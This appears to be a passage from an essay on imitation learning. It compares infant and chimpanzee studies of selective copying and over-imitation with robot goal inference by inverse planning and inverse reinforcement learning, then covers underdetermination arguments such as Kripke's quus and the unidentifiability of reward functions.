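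Zmyj also contributed to a third explanation, published the same year in *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012). A woman wrapped in a blanket is a strange sight, and the infants may have been looking at the blanket instead of at what she did with her head. The researchers repeated the original conditions and got much the same result. They then added a condition in which the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up and played ball with her feet, so that the infants could get used to it. Her hands were as occupied as before, but 11 of 15 infants copied her, compared with 4 of 14 when she wrapped herself in the blanket only after the warm-up. Motor resonance doesn't explain this either, since her hands were still under the blanket.

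The reverse test was less convincing. With two red smiley faces on the table as a distraction, 8 of 15 infants copied an adult whose hands were free, compared with 10 of 14 without the faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Beisert and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their findings rule out rational inference as the explanation. That seems too strong, since the evidence comes mainly from fifteen infants. A woman who plays ball for five minutes without letting go of her blanket might also look as if she *prefers* not to use her hands, which would still give the infants something puzzling to investigate.

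Heimann and colleagues ran two studies with 63 children in all. They expected to find the original difference but found none. The table compares their combined result with earlier ones, including a replication they describe.

| Study | Used the forehead after the adult's hands were free | Used the forehead after the adult's hands were busy or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely, Bekkering and Király | 9 of 13 (69%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
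| Beisert and colleagues | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Replication described by Heimann and colleagues | 65% | 24% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 (46%) | 17 of 37 (46%) |

By a rough calculation, a study with groups of 26 and 37 could miss a true difference of up to about 25 percentage points, but would be unlikely to miss one of 48 points, as in the original study. Differences in procedure may explain some of the discrepancy. In the studies by Heimann and colleagues, the adult didn't shiver or say that she was cold, so the infants had less reason to think she needed to hold the blanket. The replication in the table found a much weaker pattern when the adult neither spoke to the infants nor looked at them. Another experiment found the difference in 12-month-olds without any spoken cue, but only when the adult's hands were tied to the table.

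The original difference is probably real under the original conditions, since even critics of Gergely's explanation have reproduced it. Its cause is much less clear. Infants may have reasoned about why the adult used her head, but where they were looking and how they had to hold themselves could produce the same pattern. A learner can leave out an unnecessary part of a demonstration without having worked out that it was unnecessary.

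### Chimpanzees and the puzzle box

*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) tested selective copying by changing what the observer could see. A person poked a stick into a hole in the top of a box, then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out food. The first step was useless because a barrier under the top hole kept the stick away from the food. One version of the box was opaque, and the other was clear so the observer could see the stick hit the barrier, though an opaque tube hid the food.

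The observers were twelve chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda. Six began with the opaque box, and the median chimpanzee among them made 59% of its stick insertions into the useless top hole. When these six moved to the clear box, the median fell to 6%. Practice alone can't explain the fall, because the median for the six who began with the clear box was 0%. Those six continued to ignore the top hole when they got the opaque box. Horner and Whiten think these chimpanzees were applying what they had learned about the barrier, though the animals may just have been repeating what had worked.

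Two further tests supported the idea that the chimpanzees understood something about why the step was useless. Given two rakes, they chose the one that would touch the food in a median of 80% of trials. When a clear barrier blocked a rake's path to the food, they avoided that rake in a median of 75% of trials. Chance would give 50% in both tests.

The opaque box makes this experiment persuasive. Apes often solve such problems without learning much from the demonstrator. In *Push or pull*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello showed apes of all four great ape species a person either pushing or pulling open the door of a box. Most opened the box, but they also did so without a demonstration, and the demonstrations didn't influence how they did it. Such an ape would leave out a useless step because it had never learned it. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees had learned the step, as their behaviour with the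 opaque box shows, and they dropped it when they could see that it did nothing. They also tended to lift or slide the door as the demonstrator had, so they weren't interested only in the result.

Horner and Whiten then gave the boxes to sixteen children, who were just over four on average, with a sticker as the reward. The children poked the stick into the top hole of both boxes, even when they could see that it was pointless. In a pilot study, children had said they thought the game was about copying the experimenter, so in the main experiment she told them to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room. They still copied the useless step. *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning* (2005) reports a similar contrast from a procedure much like Meltzoff's. Chimpanzees mainly reproduced results, while children often reproduced actions.

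### Why children copy useless steps

Few psychologists conclude from these results that young chimpanzees understood the box better than four-year-olds did, although that would follow if selective copying were a reliable measure of understanding. Psychologists use the term over-imitation for the children's copying of steps that visibly contribute nothing, and they disagree about its cause.

Some explanations are causal. A child who sees an adult do something deliberately may come to believe that the step is necessary. Or the child may assume that the step has some unknown purpose, copy everything for now, and drop the useless parts later. This is often sensible, since children live among devices whose workings they can't see. Other explanations are social. The child may want to be like the demonstrator or be liked by her, or may think the demonstration shows how people are *supposed* to do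 it, as with clinking glasses before drinking.

To separate these, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, used objects so simple that nobody could be confused about how they worked. In one task, the demonstrator unclipped a box, tapped the lid twice, took the lid off and removed a toy duck. The experimenter then asked the child to get the duck out as quickly as possible. Afterwards, the 94 children, aged five to eight, rated each action on a scale from sensible to silly. Many had copied actions they rated as silly, and older children copied more than younger ones.

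The ratings came after the copying, so some children may have realised only afterwards that tapping the lid was silly. But probably few eight-year-olds think tapping helps to open a box. The older children also copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, which fits a social explanation. However, they copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which fits that explanation less well.

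Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021), in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, argue that both kinds of explanation are partly right. In their experiment, 5-year-olds saw one adult tear up another's drawing while a third adult comforted the victim and gave her a new picture. Either the culprit or the helper then showed the child how to get a marble out of a transparent box, including several useless steps such as pushing a lever that did nothing. The children copied the culprit as much as the helper, which would be odd if they were copying to make friends. Next, the other adult showed them the direct way. Copying fell in both groups, but only the children who had learned the useless steps from the helper still performed them more than children who had seen no demonstration.

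Schleihauf and Hoehl propose that children begin by copying quickly and without much thought, especially when an action looks as if it should have an effect. Once they know there is another way, they start to consider whom they want to follow. A child who still pushes the lever at that point has already seen the marble come out without it. The useless step may even be part of the child's goal, if the child wants to do the task the way the nice adult did.

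Faithful copying is therefore poor evidence that a learner has failed to understand the goal. The robot in the block-sweeping task could have understood the goal even if it had kept making brushing movements with the dustpan. It scooped instead, dropping a movement that the new tool made unnecessary, but it may have done so only because its pretraining data associated dustpans with scooping.

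## Inferring the goal that explains a demonstration

On one view, a learner understands a demonstration when it finds the goal that makes the demonstrated actions sensible. The learner would have to do this to reason about the goal instead of following a habit.

The idea is close to a quantitative version of Gergely and Csibra's principle of rational action. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes it as running that principle in reverse. Inverse planning starts from the actions and works out which goal would have led a sensible planner to choose them, whereas ordinary planning works from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. The paper compares this to vision, where the brain works back from an image to the scene that produced it. Many scenes could produce the same image, and many goals could produce the same action, so the observer needs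 some idea in advance of which ones are likely.

Bayes' rule combines these two considerations:

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{behaviour}) \;\propto\; P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{goal})\;P(\text{goal})$$

The last term, the prior, is how probable the goal was before the demonstration. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be if the person had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to one. Each result is the goal's posterior, its probability given the demonstration.

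The likelihood is where planning comes in. The usual rule makes an action more probable the better it serves the goal:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\big)}$$

$Q_g(s,a)$ is minus the cost of reaching goal $g$ from situation $s$ if the person starts with action $a$ and then does the best she can. $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose she can push a block straight into a bowl in ten seconds or by a roundabout route in twelve. With $\beta=1$ she takes the direct route 88% of the time, with $\beta=0.1$ only 55%, and with $\beta=0$ she picks at random. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes that this widely used rule covers only unsystematic departures from the best plan. If a demonstrator always misjudged how far the block would slide, the rule would produce misleading inferences about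 her goal.

### A block, a bowl and a coin

Suppose a person sweeps a block into a bowl and leaves a coin on the table. An observer considers three possible goals: getting the block into the bowl, clearing the table, and moving the brush along that exact arc. The person then sweeps the block in along a different arc and again leaves the coin.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of first sweep | Posterior after first sweep | Likelihood of second sweep | Posterior after second sweep |
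|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block in bowl | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Table clear | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Brush follows this arc | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

After the first sweep, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.30, 0.03 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives the posteriors, which become the priors for the second sweep.

Leaving the coin is strong evidence against "table clear", because someone who wanted a clear table would probably have swept it up too. But the first sweep is equally probable under the bowl and arc goals, so the bowl goal remains two and a half times as probable as the arc goal. An observer who concludes at this point that the person wanted the block in the bowl is relying on what people usually want. The second sweep is twelve times as probable under the bowl goal as under the arc goal, which makes the bowl goal thirty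 times as probable as the arc goal.

A prior of 0.2 is also high for one particular arc. Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, point out that any movement could be a goal, so the prior for movement goals must be divided among a huge number of them. If a hundred arcs shared the 0.2 equally, this one would get 0.002. After the first sweep alone, the probability would then be about 0.91 for the bowl and less than 0.01 for the arc, assuming that the other arcs don't fit what the person did.

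Their experiments suggest that people reason in roughly this way. In one, 128 adults watched a cartoon character called Tim jump and slide left and right in turn. Some viewers saw coloured balls and boxes in the scene, so Tim seemed to be sorting the balls by colour. Others saw him make the same movements in an empty space. Across three experiments, viewers took the movements themselves to be the goal only if the movements looked intentional and weren't an efficient way to achieve anything else.

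Schachner and Carey think this could explain over-imitation. A child who taps a lid before lifting it may have inferred that tapping was part of the adult's goal, since tapping doesn't help lift the lid.

### Rewards in place of goals

A goal such as "block in bowl" is either met or not, but people often care about several things to different degrees. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize its total reward, and a reward function defines the reward for each situation or action. The reward might be 10 points for the block in the bowl, minus 1 for every second and minus 5 for knocking the coin off the table.

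Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function under which it would be close to the best available. Its Bayesian version is the same calculation as before, with a reward function $r$ in place of the goal:

$$P(r\mid D)\;\propto\;P(r)\prod_{t}\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q_r(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q_r(s_t,a')\big)}$$

$Q_r(s_t,a_t)$ is now the total reward the person can expect if she takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ and acts well afterwards. A typical program estimates a reward function, computes how someone with that reward would behave, compares this with the demonstration, and improves the estimate. A demonstrator who slows down near the coin shows something about how much she minds knocking it off, which a list of yes-or-no goals would not capture.

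Behaviour cloning gives the robot a rule for what to do. With a reward function, the robot could instead judge any action it might take, so it could plan a new movement with a dustpan in its gripper rather than adapt the old one. It would still have to know what happens to a block on a tilting dustpan, because a reward function doesn't contain that information. It would also need the right reward function, and researchers have proved that demonstrations alone cannot uniquely identify it.

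### Side effects and intended effects

A robot that treats whatever is true at the end of a demonstration as the goal may infer the wrong goal. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person who moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. She may have wanted the crackers in storage, or they may just have been in the way of the bowl.

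Their system compares the path of the box with the shortest path that would have served each purpose. Suppose the box travelled 31 cm, the shortest way into storage was 30 cm, and 20 cm would have been enough to clear a path for the bowl. The movement then wasted 1 cm if the goal was to store the crackers and 11 cm if it was to make room. The system turns the waste into a likelihood with an exponential, as in the planning rule above. If every 10 cm of waste counts as one unit in the exponential, storage is about 2.7 times as likely as making room.

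The researchers filmed 96 demonstrations of cooking tasks in a mock kitchen, each with an object that initially blocked a step. Their system recovered exactly the right goal in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. A method that treated everything true in the final frame as intended never recovered exactly the right goal. In a real kitchen, a robot cooked tinned meat after watching a video in which the demonstrator had moved a box of sugar. The robot didn't move its own sugar box because that box was already out of the way. This looks like selective copying in infants, but the researchers know why the robot skipped the step because they built the comparison that led to it.

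Other robots have inferred goals without an explicit planner. Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues (2022), in *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference*, trained a network on 200 recorded movements of the humanoid robot Torobo, each labelled with its goal. In each movement, Torobo either put a cylinder down at a certain place or swung it up and down. Later, an experimenter moved the cylinder while Torobo watched. The network adjusted its internal variables until they reproduced what the robot was seeing, then output the corresponding goal. It identified the goal in three of five placing trials and all five swinging trials.

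Swinging is a useful test case because the goal is the movement itself, with no end state to recognise. But the network had only two types of goal to choose between, and it became unreliable when the experimenter's movements differed from the ones it had learned. A person who sees a block arrive in a bowl along an unfamiliar path can usually identify the goal just as easily. Torobo's inference was closer to recognising a familiar movement than to working out what goal would explain an unfamiliar one.

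### Inferring a program

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that tries to find an "explanation program" for a set of demonstrations. This is a short piece of Python code that takes a description of any scene and returns what the robot should achieve there, in what order and under what constraints. For example, after three demonstrations the program might amount to "put the utensils in the pot upright, in size order". In a kitchen with different utensils, the same program returns a different list of instructions.

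The system first reconstructs the demonstration as a series of facts about objects, such as that the spatula is in the pot. A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, then proposes several programs that might explain these facts. A planner, ordinary software that searches for ways to carry out a task, scores each proposal. The model receives the scores and notes on what went wrong, then proposes better programs. After a few rounds, the system keeps the highest-scoring program and uses the planner to carry it out in the new scene.

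A program scores zero if the demonstration didn't satisfy it. Otherwise, its score depends on what else the demonstrator could have done. If she carries a cup to the shelf by way of the sink, the detour suggests that the sink matters, but only if a more direct route was open to her. The planner works out alternative routes and checks whether the one she took was a good choice for someone with the proposed goal. It ranks plans that would work in many ways above plans with one easy but lucky solution, because people tend to avoid relying on luck.

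The score is also higher for goals that are specific enough. Suppose someone moves a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright throughout. The goal "mug on coaster" allows this, but it also allows tilting. If only one in fifty of the easy ways to move the mug keeps it upright, the upright path is about fifty times as probable under a goal that requires it as under "mug on coaster". The observer can therefore learn a lot from the mug staying upright, even if keeping it upright took the demonstrator almost no effort.

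Zandonati and colleagues compared the full system with the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. They tested both on 35 simulated tasks of moving shapes around a tabletop, ten of which involved conditions, counting or strict order, and on four long tasks for a real robot arm. The table gives the share of new scenes in which the inferred program led to the right result.

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's scores | Without |
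|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, mainly spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Simulated, mainly spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Simulated, with conditions, counting or order | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |
| Real-robot tasks | 3 | 57% | 10% |

Additional demonstrations helped the full system much more than they helped the model alone, as one would expect if only the full system was weighing them as evidence. People also found the simulated tasks hard, and volunteers who saw one demonstration identified the task less often than the full system did with three.

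The researchers also measured separately whether the system found the right program and whether it behaved correctly. On the real-robot tasks, the model without the planner's scores never found the right program. Its 10% success rate came from programs that happened to produce the right arrangement in some scenes. The full system found the right program for three of the four tasks but succeeded in fewer scenes than you would expect from that, mostly because the planner couldn't solve some of the cluttered ones. These percentages don't count physical accidents, although the arm often missed or dropped things when it carried out its plans.

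The system therefore sometimes succeeded without grasping the goal, and sometimes grasped the goal but failed. The researchers could tell because they could read the goal it had inferred, which isn't possible with a network like GEN-1.5.

The system would fail Meltzoff's failed-attempts test, because it can't infer a goal that none of the demonstrations achieved. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the system rules out the possibility that she wanted it on the coaster. This restriction saves computing time, but inverse planning doesn't require it. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models the demonstrator as someone with limited foresight who replans along the way, so a failed sequence can still make sense as an attempt. The paper's system inferred goals accurately even from sequences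 with failures and backtracking.

### Forecasts as a stand-in for goals

In-context imitation has no separate step in which the robot infers the goal. This becomes a problem when the table holds several objects and containers, because the same first movements could belong to several tasks. Nguyen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to supply this step in *ICLR* (short here for in-context imitation learning with visual reasoning). For each moment of the demonstration, they add a line through five points in the camera image that mark where the gripper will be between then and the end. The robot's network learns to draw such a line for its own situation before it outputs a movement.

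On a real arm, this raised the average score on unfamiliar poking tasks to 71.7%, from 48.3% for an otherwise similar network without the lines. On pick-and-place tasks, where picking up the object earned half a point, the score rose from 22.5% to 60.0%. When the demonstrations had no lines but the robot was still trained to draw its own, it scored only 40.8% on pick-and-place. So the lines in the demonstration probably helped show the robot which task to do.

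The researchers describe the lines as capturing the intent of the task. The lines do carry information about intent, since one that ends over the grey bowl rules out the red box. But a line of future positions is a forecast of movement, and it would look the same whether the person wanted the tomato in the bowl or just wanted it off the table. In simulation, the best version of the system was trained to draw lines but skipped them during the test. It averaged 54.1%, against 33.3% for the version that drew them and 16.3% for the network without lines. Training the network to forecast movement seems to have improved its performance even when it skipped the forecast during the test.

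Extra demonstrations also did little for this system. On one task it scored between 55% and 65% with one demonstration, 70% with two and 65% with three. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, a second demonstration that differs from the first should help a learner that compares possible goals, as it did with the two arcs.

### Demonstrators who mean to teach

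So far, the demonstrator has only been doing the task. A teacher also wants the observer to work out what the task is, which changes what her actions reveal. Someone clearing a table for herself may overlook a coin or not bother with it, but she would be unlikely to leave it there if she were showing a robot how to clear the table. If this lowers the likelihood of "table clear" in the first sweep from 0.1 to 0.01, its posterior drops from 0.07 to less than 0.01.

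*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) describes the actor's side of this exchange. The actor imagines an observer who is doing inverse planning and picks actions that will lead the observer to infer the intended goal. The paper uses this method to design animations in which viewers can tell that one character is helping another. By the same reasoning, a teacher who worried that the robot might treat the arc of the brush as part of the goal would sweep along a different arc the second time, to show that the arc doesn't matter.

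The meaning of a demonstration depends on what the teacher can see. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot, Leonardo, built to take this into account. A person taught Leonardo to turn on all the buttons on a table, but Leonardo could see two blue buttons that barriers hid from her. She turned on every button she could see and considered the task finished. From Leonardo's position, the natural conclusion was that the blue buttons should stay off.

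Leo kept a second record of the scene, containing only what the teacher could see, and worked out the likely goal from each point of view. It gave each candidate goal a likelihood equal to the share of examples that fitted it, and its prior favoured more specific goals. When the two answers differed, Leo pointed at a hidden button and looked at the teacher, who removed the barrier and confirmed that the button was part of the task. Asking was a sensible response to an ambiguity that more watching might not have resolved, though the paper describes only one scenario with a few buttons and gives no success rate.

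If the bowl hid the coin from the person sweeping, her leaving it behind is no evidence about what she wanted. The likelihood of "table clear" might then be 0.6, like the others, and the first sweep would leave all three probabilities unchanged. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) handles such cases by inferring the person's beliefs together with her goal, so that her actions are interpreted in light of what she thought was on the table.

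A robot should not assume that every demonstrator is teaching. The 2019 kitchen system assumed that people were trying to make their goals clear, which was reasonable for videos made as demonstrations. But in most recordings of people working in homes and factories, they move to get the work done, regardless of who is filming.

Generalist's five minutes of brushing demonstrations are harder to classify. The demonstrators presumably knew that a robot would learn from them, and they used the brush every time. If they were choosing their actions to be informative, a robot should infer that the brush matters. Ordinary inverse planning supports the same conclusion. Picking up a block with a gripper and dropping it into a bowl is probably quicker than sweeping, and the use of a needlessly slow method is evidence that the method is part of the goal. A strict inverse planner might therefore have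 been less likely than GEN-1.5 to scoop with the dustpan, unless it was also told that the demonstrators were simply following an instruction to use a brush.

### Who thought of the goals?

A sceptic could object that the designers of these systems did the understanding when they listed the options, and that the machines did only the easier part, picking from the list. In the coin example, the calculation compared the three goals it was given and could not have produced a fourth. If the person had been sweeping away crumbs that happened to surround the block, the method would still have divided the probability among the bowl, the table and the arc. Torobo was given labels for two types of goal, and the kitchen system chose from a list of known facts such as "bowl on stove".

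The objection is strong against a system that chooses from a short fixed list, because seeing that someone might want a block in a bowl, and that this is a better candidate than wanting it 14 cm from the table's edge, seems to be a large part of understanding the scene. The objection is weaker when the system builds its own candidates. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) was an early step, with a model that generated sequences of subgoals as needed. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* goes much further, because its programs can filter, count, compare and branch. It was not given the goal "put the odd one out by colour in the top right corner" in advance, and had to build it from colours, positions and ordinary programming operations.

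Its designers still supplied those ingredients. Goals on the real robot have to be expressed as relations such as "in", "on" and "holding", with constraints such as "upright", and the planner can only pick things up, move them and put them down. The system probably could not explain the sweeping demonstration, since no series of picks and places would match it. Someone would first have to add pushing to the planner's actions, and a goal such as "do it quietly" would need a new kind of fact.

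The vision-language model also draws on a great deal of human knowledge, and its proposals are plausible because people have written so much about what they do with pots and spatulas. One could say that humanity at large, rather than the designer, has done the understanding in advance, much as it does for children, who learn what bowls are for by growing up among people who use them. Where a candidate goal came from seems less important than whether the learner can drop it when the demonstration doesn't fit. When tested without the planner's scores, the model had the same human knowledge, but it never arrived at the right program on the real-robot tasks. It needed something to check its proposals against what the demonstrator had done.

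A network can also learn its range of goals without anyone writing down even the ingredients. Suppose that people's movements depend on their goals, and that a network learns to predict those movements perfectly from what has happened so far. Its predictions would then have to satisfy

$$P(\text{next action}\mid\text{past})=\sum_{g}P(\text{next action}\mid g,\text{past})\;P(g\mid\text{past}).$$

The last term is the posterior from inverse planning. After the first sweep, an ideal predictor would expect further movements that suit the bowl goal about two thirds of the time. So a network trained only to predict could come to act *as if* it were weighing the goals of the people in its recordings. Real networks predict imperfectly, and even perfect predictions wouldn't show that the network computes them by inferring goals. But the equation shows that goal inference doesn't always need a list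 of goals from the designer.

On this view, the robot with the dustpan understood its demonstrations if it scooped because the goal of getting the block into the bowl best explained what people had done with the brush. We can't tell from the video whether it scooped for that reason or out of habit.

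## Why demonstrations alone do not fix a goal

When two goals predict exactly the same demonstrations, their relative probability under Bayes' rule stays the same as in the prior. More demonstrations help only if they include a situation where the two goals would lead to different behaviour. This is a case of underdetermination, in which the same evidence fits several incompatible goals or rules.

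### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When someone asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

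Every sum she has done fits both functions. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of stones together. But the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, to mean counting for small heaps and something else for large ones. Kripke took the puzzle from Wittgenstein, who wrote that "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

Kripke didn't believe the sceptic's story, but he wanted to know what makes it false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists the answers he rejected, including an image in her mind, the greater simplicity of addition, and her disposition to answer with the sum. Her dispositions don't cover every sum, because some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer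 28 to 19 + 19, and if she meant whatever she was disposed to answer, 28 would be correct.

Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact about a person determines which rule she meant to follow, so even complete knowledge of her past behaviour and her own mind wouldn't settle it. A robot watching a person has a milder problem. There may well be a fact about what the person wanted, but the recording doesn't contain it. Kripke's harder problem returns when people ask what goal the robot itself has learned.

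### The same argument for a robot

A version for the sweeping robot has four premises:

1. The robot gets a finite number of demonstrations, here five minutes in which people always use a brush.
2. For any goal that fits them, there is another that requires the same thing in all the demonstrated situations and something different elsewhere. "Put the block in the bowl" has the rival "put the block in the bowl if you have a brush, and otherwise on the floor".
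3. The demonstrations are equally probable under both goals, because they never include a situation in which the goals differ.
4. Demonstrations that are equally probable under both goals give no reason to prefer either.

So any reason to prefer the bowl has to come from somewhere else.

Premise 3 is the easiest to attack. A teacher who wanted blocks on the floor whenever there was no brush would probably have demonstrated that too, so the lack of such a demonstration is evidence against the floor rule. But this objection assumes that she was teaching and chose her examples well, which the recordings don't establish either. The argument's conclusion also doesn't imply that the floor rule is as reasonable as the bowl rule, or that we should expect a robot to adopt it.

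Other rival interpretations are more plausible. The person with the brush may be showing where the block goes, how to keep it from tipping over, or how to hold a brush. Similarly, a tennis coach who hits a ball over the net may be showing the grip, the follow-through or where to aim. The robot sees the whole performance and doesn't know which parts the person means to demonstrate. Some roboticists call this the motor Gavagai problem, after an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but also "rabbit parts" or "a moment in the life of a rabbit", and pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts.

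Varying the demonstrations rules out many of these possibilities, as the second arc did in the example of the block and the coin. But the demonstrations always have something in common. Demonstrators who change the arc, the hand and the bowl may still be working at a table, indoors, with a wooden block.

### Many rewards explain one behaviour

The mathematical version of the problem concerns reward functions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions would make a person's observed policy the best possible one. A reward function $R$ does so exactly when, for every action $a$,

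$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0.$$

$P_\pi$ gives the probability of moving from each situation to every other if the person follows her policy $\pi$, and $P_a$ gives the same probabilities if she takes action $a$ instead. The number $\gamma$, which is below one, makes later rewards count for less. The total reward she can expect from each situation if she sticks to her policy is $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$. In words, she would never gain by taking some other action once and then going back to her policy.

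A reward function fits a demonstration if the demonstrator could not have received more reward by acting differently. A reward of zero everywhere always passes this test, because all behaviour receives the same reward. If $R$ passes, so does $2R$. Usually, many other reward functions also pass, and they differ in ways that matter.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish ambiguity about a person's reward that watching them in other environments can remove from ambiguity that always remains. No observation can settle the reward's units or baseline. A person would make the same choices whether four situations were worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it hardly matters which description is true. Observation also cannot rule out that the reward is zero everywhere, since a person who wants nothing might do anything.

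Changing an agent's environment can remove some of the ambiguity about its goal. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square $x$. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a little reward from square $y$ on the way. Moving the walls can reveal which. If the agent settles for $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four, $y$ has some value to it, and the distances indicate how much.

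Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can find the rewards of $d$ situations to within $\epsilon$ using a number of experiments that grows only in proportion to $\log(d/\epsilon)$. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of situations to find the best and the worst. The agent then chooses between each remaining situation and a gamble on those two, and the odds at which it switches reveal the situation's value. A single environment can leave the rewards much more uncertain. In simulated mazes with 100 squares and a top reward of 10, the best estimate from one maze was typically wrong by more than 5 on some square.

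For the sweeping task, an experimenter could put a quicker tool next to the brush and see whether the demonstrator switches. This would show whether the brush matters to her if she acts in her own best interest, as the proof assumes.

### What someone wants and how well she pursues it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns it into her behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. The planner includes her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

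The split is never unique. The table gives three explanations for why someone always sweeps the block into the bowl, and what a competent robot would do if it adopted the reward function from each.

| Planner | Reward for block in bowl | Explanation of the sweeping | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best action for $R$ | +1 | She wants the block in the bowl | Put the block in the bowl |
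| Anti-rational: picks the worst action for $-R$ | −1 | She wants it kept out and always does the opposite of what would help | Keep the block out of the bowl |
| Indifferent: sweeps whatever the reward | 0 | She wants nothing and sweeps anyway | Anything |

In the planning rule used for goal inference, a negative $\beta$ is a simple counterpart to the anti-rational planner. For a single choice, the rule gives each action the same probability with $\beta=-1$ and reward $-R$ as it does with $\beta=1$ and reward $R$. Goal inference normally assumes that $\beta$ is positive, and no demonstration could establish that.

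More demonstrations wouldn't settle what the person wants, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation. Her annoyance when the block falls on the floor wouldn't settle it either, because annoyance is more behaviour. It is evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes that people get annoyed when they don't get what they want.

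Preferring the simplest explanation does not pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the anti-rational explanation is about as simple as the rational one, since it only adds two minus signs. The indifferent explanation is close to the simplest possible, because its program contains only her policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. A realistic explanation needs a longer program because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are.

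They proved the first two results for any programming language in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. They conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, citing the complexity of human biases and the failure of many attempts to find a simple theory of them. This seems plausible. Even without the conjecture, the result about minus signs is a problem for choosing a reward function by simplicity, because it leaves two opposite reward functions almost equally simple.

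Robot designers usually assume that people mostly do what gets them what they want. Smaller errors in that assumption, such as overestimating a clumsy demonstrator's skill, are more worrying. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report earlier experiments in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced them. They also point out that an imitator may not need the true reward function, as long as the one it has helps it imitate. But a robot that uses that function to work out what to do with a dustpan could go wrong.

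### Brake lights and coins

Researchers have also found trained systems that learned a wrong explanation of their data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. Suppose the camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking very well from the light alone, and it may then fail to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered, the network has to use its view of the road.

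More information can therefore make a cloned policy worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, the policy with this extra input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They saw the same pattern in another group's results from a realistic driving simulation. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the human driver more accurately than one without it, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38).

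One solution was to train a single network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then test different subsets to see which led to good results. Alternatively, the system could ask an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led the network to choose different actions. This took far fewer questions than DAgger because the questions only had to distinguish between a limited set of explanations.

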